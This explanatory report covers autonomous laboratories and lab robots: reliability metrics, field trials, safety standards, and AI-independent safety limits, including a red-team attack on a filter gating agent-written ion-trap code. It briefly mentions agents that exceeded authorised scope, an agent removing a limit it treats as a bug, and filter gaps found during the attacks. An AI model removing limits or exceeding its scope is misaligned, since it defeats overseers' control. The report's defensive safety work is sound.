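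In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers asked whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later received a correction. The robots had mixed and baked the powders and the instruments had measured the products, but the dispute was over how to interpret the measurements.

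X-ray diffraction makes such disputes possible because more than one crystal structure may fit the same data. The instrument records the angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays, and software looks for a structure that would produce the same pattern. If two metals in a compound scatter X-rays similarly, a known material in which they are mixed at random can look much like a new one in which they alternate. A program with the ordered structure on its list of targets may find a good match and report a success even if the sample is the known material.

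The A-Lab's record is probably decent evidence that the equipment can bake powders overnight with a student on call, but weaker evidence that the software can identify what came out of the furnace. The laboratory is installing a furnace system that tracks each synthesis as it happens. At present, the researchers know what went in and what came out, but not the reactions in between.

The faster a laboratory works, the more experiments an undetected error can affect. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher. If it misreads its results for a week before anyone checks, the error affects about as many experiments as one person would do in two years.

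### What a report should count

An intervention is any human action during a run that the system needed to continue or remain safe. Restocking during a run counts, even though everyone expects it, but preparing lysate the week before does not, because nobody needs to be there at night to do it. The cases here and the overnight pauses in QuEra's laser work suggest counting at least five types of intervention.

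| Type of intervention | Example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Restocking | Reagents for AutoDNA | The run stops when supplies run out |
| Remote repair | A student clearing a halt at the A-Lab | The run waits |
| Physical handling | The operator who carried Tetsuwan's plate | The run waits, and samples may deteriorate |
| Advice to the agent | Genentech's explanation of the bubbles | The agent may keep spoiling wells |
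| Approval | Claude stopping to ask at QuEra | The run waits |

A report should also give how long each intervention could have waited. A laboratory can predict when reagents will run out and refill them before everyone goes home, but an agent that is making foam needs advice within minutes. A total count of interventions would not show this difference, and a system that needs twenty refills a week may be much closer to running unattended than one that needs urgent advice twice.

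Changes between runs need an entry separate from interventions. Ginkgo's new stocks, DNA and lysate each changed the system, but they were not interventions because no run was waiting for them. The report should give the results before and after each change, so that readers don't treat all 480 plates as repetitions of one procedure.

elmerdata.ai asks for all trials and their exclusions, along with the types of failure and the human help that each trial required. A run should count from the moment it starts, even if people abandon it or the agent discards the plate on its own judgement, as an agent at Carnegie Mellon did. When an AI designs the experiments, the report should also say how many designs the validation program rejected. If it rejected a third of GPT-5's plates, the safety and quality of the campaign depended heavily on that program, and a laboratory with a weaker one shouldn't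 expect the same results.

Excluding data can be legitimate, and Tetsuwan had good reason to drop readings affected by bubbles. But the laboratory should set the exclusion rule before it sees the results and report how many readings the rule removed. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the exclusions removed bad readings or just made the results look better.

Errors that people find only afterwards belong in a separate list that says how each was found. Smith and colleagues did this for their two flawed plates, but most reports don't. To find such errors, a laboratory has to keep records of sample identities, calibrations, software versions and sensor readings. As elmerdata.ai notes, the agent's transcript isn't enough because it isn't evidence of what the instruments physically did.

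The list of known errors will always be incomplete, but a laboratory can estimate how many it has missed by planting errors. Suppose it secretly swaps reagents in 20 wells and its checks find 15 of the swaps. If the same checks found 6 real errors, about 8 probably occurred. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, but people tend to plant kinds of errors they have already thought of.

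Tests of safety limits should also be counted separately, because processing a thousand plates without coming near a temperature limit doesn't show whether the limit works. elmerdata.ai suggests reporting how the system handles rejected commands, conflicting actions, out-of-date information and withdrawn permissions separately from how often it completes its tasks.

These counts can change a headline figure a good deal. Suppose a laboratory starts 200 plates in a month and finishes 180. Someone clears a jam or advises the agent on 9 of the finished plates, and an audit later finds the wrong reagent in 3 others. The laboratory can truthfully report a completion rate of 90%, but at most 168 of the 200 plates, or 84%, ran correctly without help. If the auditors checked a random half of the plates, they probably missed about 3 more errors, and the figure is closer to 82%.

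## Robots outside prepared workspaces

Most of the equipment described so far works at stations that people arranged for it. The Liverpool robot touches a fixed cube to locate itself before it reaches for a vial. On a bench that several people share, the cube, the rack and the vial may have moved since yesterday. A robot there has to cope with new objects, changed light and people walking past, and it has to do so for hours if it works unattended. Robots usually failed in the largest recent trial in such places.

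### From camera images to movements

In robotics, a policy is the program that chooses a robot's next movement from its sensor readings. Engineers can write a policy by hand for a robot that always does the same thing. A learned policy is a neural network that developers train mainly on recordings of people steering the robot through the task by remote control.

One widely used kind of robot policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in camera images, the current joint positions and an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster", and outputs numbers. For the SO-101, a cheap single arm, these are six target positions, one for each of five joints and one for the gripper. The policy usually computes a short series of targets, the arm carries out some of them, and the policy then processes new images. As fusheng-ji notes in *From π0 to π0.7*, an arm can't pause before its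 next command the way a chatbot can, because objects slip and delays build up in the meantime.

Small errors can compound because skilled operators keep the gripper close to the right path, so their recordings contain few examples of anything else. Suppose the network closes the gripper a centimetre too far left and the mug tips. The camera now shows a tilted mug, which hardly ever appeared in training, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong and may lead to an even less familiar image.

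A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Let a task have T steps, and let the chance of a mistake at each step be ε. If the policy recovers from every mistake at once, it makes εT wrong movements per task on average. If a mistake spoils every later step as well, the average is roughly

εT²/2

With 300 steps and a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each, the policy makes an average of 0.03 wrong movements per task if it recovers immediately from every mistake, and about 4.5 if it never recovers. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure but quadruples the second. Real policies fall between the two because they recover from some mistakes, and recordings of mistakes and corrections help them do so.

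In a new room, the policy can be in an unfamiliar situation before it makes any mistake. The table may be higher, the light may come from a window, or the camera may sit at a slightly different angle.

### Five measures that announcements mix

If a robot's *success per attempt* at a one-minute task is 95%, a robot working continuously will fail about three times an hour and 24 times in an eight-hour shift. A ten-minute video of it would still have a 60% chance of showing no failures.

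*Interventions per hour* depend on how often the robot can recover from a failure by itself. If it recovers from two failures out of three, it needs a person once an hour. *Throughput* is the number of successful results per hour, which is 57 here if failures take no extra time. If every failure stops the robot for five minutes until someone clears it, an average attempt takes 1.25 minutes and throughput falls to about 46.

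*Time to failure* matters most overnight, when nobody is there to clear the first failure. This robot would then stop after about 20 minutes on average. To fail only once per shift, it would have to succeed 99.8% of the time. *Harm* is the effect of failures on people, equipment and samples. Twenty-four dropped socks do no harm, but one dropped bottle of acid can injure somebody, and none of the other measures distinguishes the two.

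Remote operators can make all five measures hard to interpret. If an operator takes over through a camera whenever the robot gets stuck, the robot may finish every task without anybody entering the room. Its success rate would then reflect the combined performance of the robot and the operator. The operator's time also limits how many robots each operator can serve. If each robot needs three five-minute takeovers an hour, one operator could serve at most four robots, and fewer in practice because two will sometimes need help at once.

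### A trial at 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, paid operators invented tasks using whatever objects were at hand and typed an instruction for each. Two AI systems then attempted the task one after the other, on the same robot with the same set-up, and the operator didn't know which system was which. None of the systems had been trained on the particular task.

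The trial tested five VLAs and three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) in 5,699 comparisons, each on a different task. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six categories, which ranged from picking up objects to using tools. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks that the operators had rated easy (1 to 4 out of 10) to 0.4% on the hardest (9 or 10). Average progress through a task fell from 56.6% to 3.5%.

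The general models did about as well as vision-language-action models (VLAs), the policies built for robots. In 901 comparisons, the general model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and they tied in 242. Claude and GPT-6 Astra averaged 11 to 12 percentage points more progress than their opponents, while Grok averaged 7.5 points less. General knowledge apparently helps in an unfamiliar kitchen or office, but not enough to leave the robot there unattended.

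Some of these tasks were probably harder than any a laboratory would give a robot. But even at the 30.7% success rate for easy tasks, a robot repeating a one-minute task would fail about 42 times an hour.

MolmoAct2 performed best of the five VLAs in all six categories. Several people who ran the trial also helped develop MolmoAct2, and two of the three sets of recordings used to prepare the VLAs came from the MolmoAct2 project. Blinding the operators reduces the risk of bias in judging, but it can't remove an advantage from familiar training data. Even with any such advantage, MolmoAct2's success rates were only 6% to 13%.

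### Ranking robots fairly

Because the tasks differed, a raw success rate would partly depend on which systems happened to get the easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated the ability of each system and the difficulty of each task together. Their model gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the system's ability and β is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the system succeeds half the time. If the ability is two units higher than the difficulty, P is 88%, and if it is two units lower, P is 12%. So a robot can drop from 88% to 12% without any change in the robot, simply because somebody gives it a task four units harder. The operators' ratings supply a first estimate of difficulty, which the results then adjust. If both systems fail, for example, the task was probably hard.

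The method builds on *RoboArena* (2025), a network of evaluators who also chose their own tasks and rooms. The evaluators made more than 600 double-blind comparisons of seven policies, which ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at a central site did. This result supports testing in varied conditions even when the goal is only to compare policies.

A dependable ranking required many sites, though. Nguyen and colleagues randomly split their sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For two types of robot, the halves agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems. For the SO-101 they agreed on only 59%, where chance would give 50%. A laboratory may therefore learn little from tests at a few other sites about which SO-101 policy will be best on its own bench.

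In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) LBM Team (2025) compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team ran blind, randomized trials in simulation and on real robots in a controlled setting. Policies trained on many tasks were more successful and more robust, and they could learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed. Randomizing the order of trials protects the comparison from changes during the day, such as the change in sunlight if one policy always ran in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

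Rankings and comparisons do not show that a robot is ready for unattended work, because the best of eight systems may still fail at nine tasks out of ten.

### One hundred demonstrations on site

In a separate part of the trial, Nguyen and colleagues first trained the five VLAs for the test conditions. For each of 20 tasks, people recorded 100 demonstrations with the same robot and in the same place as the test. Each VLA trained on those recordings and then made 25 attempts, with objects placed somewhat differently each time.

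The best result came from π0.5, a policy that its maker, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, had presented as able to clean up an entirely new kitchen or bedroom. After task-specific training, it succeeded in 117 of 125 attempts (93.6%) on a two-armed robot called the Bimanual-YAM and reached 84% on the Franka, a research-grade single arm. Without that training, it had ranked fourth of the five VLAs on the Bimanual-YAM and last on the Franka. The two parts of the trial used different tasks and different starting versions of the policy, so the training may not explain the whole change. The change is still a strong hint that recordings from a laboratory's own bench matter more than a policy's reputation for coping with new places.

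A robot with a 93.6% success rate on a one-minute task would still fail about four times an hour. That rate is an average, and results varied by task. π0.5 opened a microwave in all 25 attempts but stacked cups in only 18. Even the perfect microwave result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. Other policies varied more between tasks. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in a holder. MolmoAct2 put the marker away in 22 of 25 attempts but never opened the drawer. A laboratory therefore has to test each task separately, even when the arm and policy stay the same.

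A nearly finished task can also be hazardous. When asked to close a laptop, MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 of 25 attempts but finished closing it in only 7. On a distant camera, a nearly closed incubator door would look much like a closed one, and the cells inside would slowly cool. Checking that the door had latched would catch the failure.

On the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid, none of the five policies completed any of the five tasks in a total of 625 attempts. The tasks included carrying a box and hanging up keys. Average progress ranged from 13% to 23% across the policies.

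The trial also shows why harm should be recorded separately from success. Operators could stop any attempt that threatened to damage the robot or its surroundings, and such attempts counted as failures. They ended the evaluation of one policy on the YAM's drawer task after a single attempt, and of another on its microwave task after nine. Both policies have a success rate of 0% on those tasks, the same as a policy that failed 25 times without threatening any damage.

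### Humanoids on long shifts

Humanoid robots in factories have much longer track records, but in much more orderly settings. In June 2026, BMW announced that Figure 03, a humanoid made by Figure AI, would start sorting parts at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The previous model, Figure 02, had helped build more than 30,000 cars over 10 months by inserting sheet-metal parts for welding, according to TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026).

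Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile for investors, reports that the earlier robot handled more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour and three per car. The profile also describes daily ten-hour shifts over 11 months, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, and 11 months contain about 240 weekdays. Either the robot worked roughly every other weekday, or the total leaves out time when it stood idle. The difference matters because someone planning unattended work wants to know how long the robot stands idle after a fault.

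These totals cover throughput and hours, but not how often the robot misplaced a part or a person stepped in. They are decent evidence that a humanoid can keep doing one job in a place designed for that job. The welding record applies only partly to Figure 03's new job, because the parts there arrive unsorted in large containers.

In May 2026, Figure AI livestreamed its humanoids sorting packages around the clock. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes the job as moving each package from one conveyor belt to another and turning its shipping label so that a scanner can read it. The company had planned an eight-hour run. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, reported almost 50,000 packages after nearly 40 hours, with no reported failures. By 22 May, the company's count had reached about 249,560 packages in 200 hours, according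 to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). Both totals average roughly 1,250 packages an hour, or one every three seconds, so the overall pace did not drop.

What the run shows about reliability depends on what counts as a failure. If "no failures" means that sorting never stopped, then 200 hours is good evidence that stops average less than one every 67 hours or so. But Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes handoffs between several robots, and a line with a replacement waiting can run much longer than any one robot. "No failures" could also mean that every label faced the right way, but somebody would have had to check the packages to establish that. An error rate of one in a hundred would have left about 2,500 labels facing the wrong way without interrupting the sorting. TechRadar's *Figure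 AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* says only that the robots seemed to have done the job "mostly as required".

The company says that nobody steered the robots remotely, but TechRadar reports that some viewers doubted the livestream was fully real. An outside observer with access to the control logs could settle this, and could also count wrong labels and instances of human help. The robots did only one type of job, at the company's own headquarters, so the test is evidence about their endurance but offers little about how they would handle new rooms or unfamiliar objects.

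### New tasks with a human coach

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) addresses unfamiliar tasks more directly. The company reports that π0.7, released in April 2026 as a successor to π0.5, folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes as reliably as its earlier models specialised for each job. It gives throughput as a ratio to that of those models, which shows that π0.7 is about as fast or faster, but not how many shirts it folds in an hour.

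To test transfer to a new robot, the company had π0.7 fold T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although it had no recordings of those arms folding. The model succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. This matched the success rate of expert operators who had an average of 375 hours of practice but were steering these arms through the task for the first time. The result is impressive as a test of learning, but a laboratory would usually be choosing between a robot and a technician working by hand, who would fold nearly every shirt correctly.

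When Physical Intelligence told its robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, without further guidance, the robot made some false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a second model on those spoken instructions so that the robot could give itself the steps. The coaching counts as an intervention even though the person touched nothing, like the advice Claude needed at Genentech.

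The new task may have been similar to examples in the robot's training data. The company searched that data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from DROID, a public collection. It considers them quite different from what its robot did. However, The Decoder watched the DROID video and saw an arm open an air fryer's drawer and put a bottle inside, which is close to loading a sweet potato.

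The company replies that recombining known skills is what generalization means, and that the distinction makes no difference in practice. That may be true in a kitchen, but a laboratory deciding whether the robot can handle an unfamiliar centrifuge would need to know whether the training data included anything similar. The company acknowledges that the data are so large and varied that nobody can say with certainty which tasks are new, so the only safe course is to test the robot on that centrifuge.

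### Laboratory tasks in simulation

Laboratories add difficulties that kitchens mostly lack. Tubes and liquids are often transparent, so a camera records the background through them. Instrument screens change, and a pipette tip has to enter an opening a few millimetres wide.

Lan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated biology laboratory, *AutoBio*, to test VLAs on such work. It includes digital copies of real instruments, realistic rendering of transparent materials, working displays and extra physics for mechanisms common in laboratories. The tasks come from biology protocols and have three levels of difficulty. Leading VLAs had significant gaps in precise handling, visual reasoning and following instructions.

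These weaknesses can cause different kinds of loss. An arm that misses a rack by three millimetres will probably jam or drop something, and a sensor may detect the error. A misinterpreted instruction may instead cause a silent failure, in which the arm puts the wrong tube in the right place without jamming or dropping anything.

Simulation allows thousands of repeatable trials without breaking glassware, so it is an inexpensive way to reject a policy. It isn't enough to approve one, because simulated liquids, friction and cameras differ from real ones. A policy that succeeds in AutoBio would still have to succeed on a real lab bench.

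### What safety standards demand

Safety standards for robots mainly address injury to people. The international standard for industrial arms, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025 and has one part on the robot and another on its integration into a workplace. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, the second part now includes the force and pressure limits that used to be in a separate document on robots working close to people. It also uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", which reflects the fact that safety depends on how an arm is used. For example, a gentle arm becomes dangerous when it holds a scalpel.

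An installer can meet such requirements by fencing the arm off, stopping it when a sensor detects somebody nearby, or limiting its speed and force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. None of these measures depends on how the arm chooses its movements, which is a great advantage with a learned policy because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. But the measures address only contact with people, so an arm that complies with them can still knock over a flask of solvent, and a force limit doesn't show how often that will happen.

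Existing safety standards don't fully cover legged robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't address industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill the gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication might come around mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates publication in 2027.

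Cutting the power normally makes a fixed arm harmless, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright. An emergency stop that cuts power could make a 60 kg robot fall on the person who pressed the button. To stop safely, the robot has to do something like sit down under control, which requires part of it to still be working.

The draft covers workplaces that restrict public access, which would presumably include many laboratories. But according to ISO's summary, it excludes several common laboratory hazards, including potentially explosive atmospheres, ionizing radiation and dangerous loads such as acids. A walking robot that carries acid between two fume hoods would therefore need a risk assessment that goes well beyond this standard. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person. It requires makers to address significant hazards during intended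 use and foreseeable misuse, but the summary doesn't mention learned policies, which can misjudge an unfamiliar object without any misuse or hardware fault.

Homes have even less guidance. ISO is revising ISO 13482, which is 12 years old. The proposed text covers identifying hazards and assessing risks, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), it sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that this is a problem because people and robots work together in complex ways at home. Prather says in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook untrained users. New students in a laboratory are arguably untrained users too.

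### Whether deployment will remove the failures

Robot makers respond that failures come from gaps in the training data that only robots at work can fill. In the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Xinrui Bi of the robot maker AgiBot says that robots can't yet run fully on their own at scale "because there is not enough data". Charlie Kemp of Hello Robot, which makes robots for people with limited mobility, says that nobody really knows what a robot can do until it tries.

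One hundred local demonstrations per task were enough to bring π0.5 above 90% on one robot. Physical Intelligence developed π*0.6 to learn from its own experience, then used some of that experience to train a later model, π0.7. Figure found that eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations could produce a capable policy for handling packages. Deployment also exposes worn hardware. According to Sacra, Figure redesigned the electronics in its robot's forearms and wrists after the months at BMW.

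But more data doesn't always help. The G1 humanoid also received 100 demonstrations per task and completed none of them. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model got worse when trained on more recordings of lower quality, but kept improving when each recording was labeled for quality. Deployment data are therefore useful only if someone or something can tell good runs from bad ones, because a robot may otherwise learn from its own undetected failures.

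The livestream also provides few or no examples of rare faults, which are the ones laboratories most need data on. A fault that occurs in one package out of 10,000 would appear about 25 times in the livestream's 249,560 packages, but a fault that occurs in one out of a million would most likely not appear at all. A warehouse can wait for such examples because a misplaced parcel does little harm. A laboratory can't wait for 25 dropped bottles of something toxic, so it will have to stage the drops with water or prevent the harm in some other way.

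The makers' argument will become easier to test because Physical Intelligence opened a trial service in October 2026 that lets customers train its models on their own recordings and run them on their own robots. A laboratory could count failures on its own bench before and after each round of training, using objects and positions it had kept out of the recordings. Physical Intelligence can also run the trained model on its servers, but then the network connection could drop while the arm is holding a flask. More demonstrations can't fix that fault, so equipment in the room has to control whether the arm holds on, puts the flask down or lets go.

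## Safety limits that do not depend on the AI model

One reason to keep some control in equipment outside the AI model is that the network connection can be lost. Another is that AI models often misjudge laboratory hazards, even when they do well on test questions about them.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 laboratory tasks. Cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists recorded the scenes at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The tasks ranged from a single action, such as pouring, to work that requires the robot to move around the laboratory. Each task had one of four danger levels. At the second highest level, the robot should stop and alert somebody, and at the highest it should refuse.

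Every model took two tests. The first had 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In the second, the model had to name what was unsafe, explain what could go wrong and write a plan. The safety score is the average of ten measures of those answers.

| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (%) | Dangerous tasks rated too low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |
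| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (32b) | 74.1 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

On average, the models scored 32 percentage points lower on the second test than on the first. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score but underestimated the danger in nearly half of the tasks at the two highest levels. Fourteen models scored between 73% and 79% on multiple choice, and their safety scores ranged from 35% to 54%. RoboBrain, a model built for robots, did worse than most general models.

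The two scores aren't on the same scale, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer but loses marks in the second test for every hazard it leaves out. People's scores dropped by only five points, which suggests that harder marking isn't the main cause of the models' drop. However, these people were trained annotators and may have known what kind of answer the markers wanted.

Part of the problem is visual perception, since Sun and colleagues found that the models concentrated on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected glassware. Better cameras and newer models may raise the scores. No robot carried out the plans, so the scores don't show how often a robot would cause an accident. But even Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on the dangerous tasks, underrated the danger of almost a quarter of them, so a laboratory can't count on a model to refuse such tasks. The 2026 tests in which AI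 agents exceeded their authorised scope are another reason for limits that don't depend on the agent obeying them.

### From range checks to interlocks

The simplest limit is a check on the command itself. For example, a command to heat something must specify a heater and a temperature within the allowed range. The drivers in the Model Hardware Standard enforce limits of this kind.

*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agent's computer has no access to the instrument drivers. The agent submits a request, and a program with fixed rules checks that the numbers are in range, that the request meets the hardware safety rules and that no other job is waiting or running. A second computer then runs the job. The agent may read the control code, but a person must approve any change to it, because an agent that kept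 hitting a limit could otherwise treat the limit as a bug and remove it.

Range checks are poor at catching unit errors. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute and others in multiples of gravity. Both kinds may accept 3,000. In a rotor with a 10 cm radius, 3,000 revolutions per minute produces only about 1,000 times gravity, a third of the force needed if the protocol specifies 3,000 times gravity. The centrifuge runs normally, but the sample doesn't separate properly.

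The result of a range check also doesn't depend on what is happening in the room. Yang and colleagues propose keeping a central table of the laboratory's current state and checking it before each step. A request to heat to 80 °C would go through only if the heater was free, within its safe operating range and properly calibrated.

Their examples show what can go wrong without such a check. A centrifuge can spread an infectious sample as a fine mist if its rotor isn't sealed, but the command to spin is the same whether or not it is sealed, and the centrifuge's software usually has no record of the seal or the sample. A plate sealer stays hot after it finishes, so sending a person or a robot to it too early can cause a burn even if every command is correct. If a connection times out just after the software sends a pump the command to run, the software has no confirmation of whether the pump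 ran, and repeating the command may deliver a double dose.

The table is reliable only if the information in it is correct. Few centrifuges can sense whether the rotor is sealed, so a person would probably have to enter this and could enter it wrongly. An incubator that has drifted out of calibration may display its set temperature while the chamber is colder. Checking the calibration date would catch an overdue calibration, but not a sensor that drifted a month after its last calibration.

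Yang and colleagues applied their design to a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. The laboratory measured how well a lithium salt solution conducts electricity at six concentrations, and the results agreed with earlier studies. This shows that the software can run a real experiment, but they don't report a trial in which a safety check had to stop anything.

Simulation can find problems that involve several movements. For example, two arm positions may each be allowed even though the path between them goes through a bottle. *UniLabOS* (2025), which presents control software for automated laboratories, describes rehearsing commands in simulation first to look for collisions and positions the arm can't reach. The simulation contains only objects that somebody has modelled or sensors have reported, so it may miss a bottle someone left on the bench.

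Hardware interlocks are the last of these limits to act and usually the hardest to get around. Many centrifuges won't spin with the lid open, whatever command the controlling script sends. Other instruments only raise an alarm and rely on the software to respond. Yang and colleagues say that manufacturers rarely document whether a device has an interlock or only an alarm. A laboratory has to find out for each device, because a missing software check does little harm if there is an interlock but may cause an accident if there is only an alarm.

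An emergency stop button only works if somebody presses it, so it is nearly useless in an empty room. People are also too slow to stop some processes. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash heating, which takes a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. A sensor can trigger the stop circuit instead, if it detects the fault.

### A safety gate for trapped ions

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Duke University and the University of Maryland that combines several of these checks. Its developers tried hard to break it. They let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 run experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held by electric fields in a vacuum. The agent wrote its own control programs instead of choosing from routines that people had prepared, so nobody could approve a list of programs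 in advance.

A program called the safety filter sits between the agent and the equipment. It follows fixed rules and contains no language model. It forwards a command only if the command comes with a token, which is a permission tied to that command's exact contents. If the agent changes the command, it needs a new token.

| Operation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A script that keeps simulated devices within their limits | The simulation clears it |
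| A script that exceeds a limit | The filter blocks it |
| Switching off the field that holds the ions | A person must approve |
| Restarting or erasing the main controller | A person must approve |
| Driving the magnetic coil from an outside instrument | A person must approve, because the simulation doesn't cover the instrument |
| Opening the oxygen valve | The filter always refuses |
| Heating the oven that supplies the atoms | The agent has no connection to the oven |

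Before approving a script, the filter scans its code for forbidden constructions. It then runs the script on a separate computer, with software models in place of the real devices. This produces a list of every operation the script would perform, and the filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with the relevant device's limits. If the simulation can't produce a definite result, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.

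This method has trouble with scripts that react to measurements. The simulated light detector always reports zero, so the simulation follows only one path through the script. A script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has about a million paths, and one with a loop that repeats until a reading changes may have no fixed number of paths. Wang and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only for scripts whose operations don't depend on what they measure.

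All the calibrations they ran were of that kind, but many laboratory procedures aren't. For example, a script that adds acid until the pH reaches 7 has to respond to each reading, so a gate like this one couldn't clear it automatically. A person would have to approve it, or another limit would have to apply while it ran.

### What the attacks on the gate found

Wang and colleagues attacked the gate on the Maryland equipment with 1,932 scripts, some written by people and some by language models. They also ran about 250 tests of the gate's internal workings. The filter stopped every command meant to take a device past its configured limit, including those in which the excess built up over repeated loops. No attempt to reuse a single-use token or forge the log succeeded.

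People are tempted to switch off a filter that blocks too much, so false alarms also matter. The filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate on similar scripts is probably below 0.5%, though the rate could differ for other experiments.

The attacks also exposed three gaps. The code scan can't recognise every disguised forbidden operation. The simulation doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, so a script may behave differently on the real ones. One software path can run a file before the filter has reviewed it. Wang and colleagues have left that path open for now to keep the agent efficient, but plan to close it. They also plan to replace the list of forbidden constructions with a list of permitted ones. The filter would then reject unfamiliar code instead of admitting it, which would cause some false alarms.

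Other risks are the operator's responsibility. If somebody sets a limit too high, the filter will enforce the wrong limit. If somebody lowers it later, scripts the filter approved under the old limit stay approved until a person cancels them. The paper is inconsistent about unlisted devices. It first says the filter blocks scripts that use them, but later says these devices are outside the filter's scope and the scripts pass. A laboratory should test how the software handles unlisted devices before relying on it.

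These tests are much better evidence than a design on paper, but they don't settle whether the equipment can be left unattended. The attackers were trying to cause failures, so the results don't show how often an agent doing ordinary work would write a dangerous script. The Maryland trial ran on live control hardware but without signals from ions. The Duke trial used real ions, but people relocked lasers and reloaded ions by hand. Wang and colleagues have yet to do a long unattended run.

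### Slowing down before the edge

For equipment that has to respond to measurements, a limit can act continuously during the run. *Safe-SDL* borrows a method for this from control theory. It starts with the operating envelope, which it writes as a set of conditions on the laboratory's state x, a list of quantities such as temperatures, pressures, positions and the amount of each material. The system is inside the envelope when

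cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i

Each cᵢ stands for one requirement. For a pressure limit of 2 bar, cᵢ would be the pressure in bar minus 2. Other requirements can keep a robot arm out of a certain area or keep incompatible chemicals apart.

A system can exceed a known limit because its equipment takes time to respond. If a heater warms a flask at 2 °C per second and takes three seconds to respond, a cut-off at 80 °C will let the flask reach about 86 °C. The heater should warm the flask more slowly as it approaches the limit.

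A control barrier function produces this behaviour. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. In the simplest version, the controller must always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

For a flask that must stay below 80 °C, the margin is h = 80 − T. When the temperature rises by 1 °C, h falls by 1, so dh/dt = −dT/dt and the condition becomes

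dT/dt ≤ α(80 − T)

With α = 0.1 per second, the permitted heating rates are:

| Temperature | Fastest permitted heating |
|---|---|
| 50 °C | 3 °C per second |
| 70 °C | 1 °C per second |
| 79 °C | 0.1 °C per second |
| 80 °C | None |

If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt). That number shrinks but never reaches zero, so a flask that starts below 80 °C stays below it. From 70 °C, the heater would need at least 23 seconds to reach 79 °C. A larger α allows a faster approach but leaves less room for delays. Above 80 °C the permitted rate is negative, so the controller has to cool the flask.

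The AI can still choose the temperature. If it sends a command to heat at 2 °C per second when the temperature is 50 °C, the controller passes the command on unchanged. At 70 °C, the controller reduces the same command to 1 °C per second. In general, the controller uses the safe command closest to the AI's, so a bad command does little more than slow the work. If there are several limits, such as temperature and pressure, each has its own mathematical function, and the controller must satisfy them all.

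The guarantee is mathematical and holds if the measurements are right, the controller acts quickly enough and the equipment can do what the condition requires. *Safe-SDL* reports no equipment tests of its own claims with described methods and data. It says future versions will include results from deployment.

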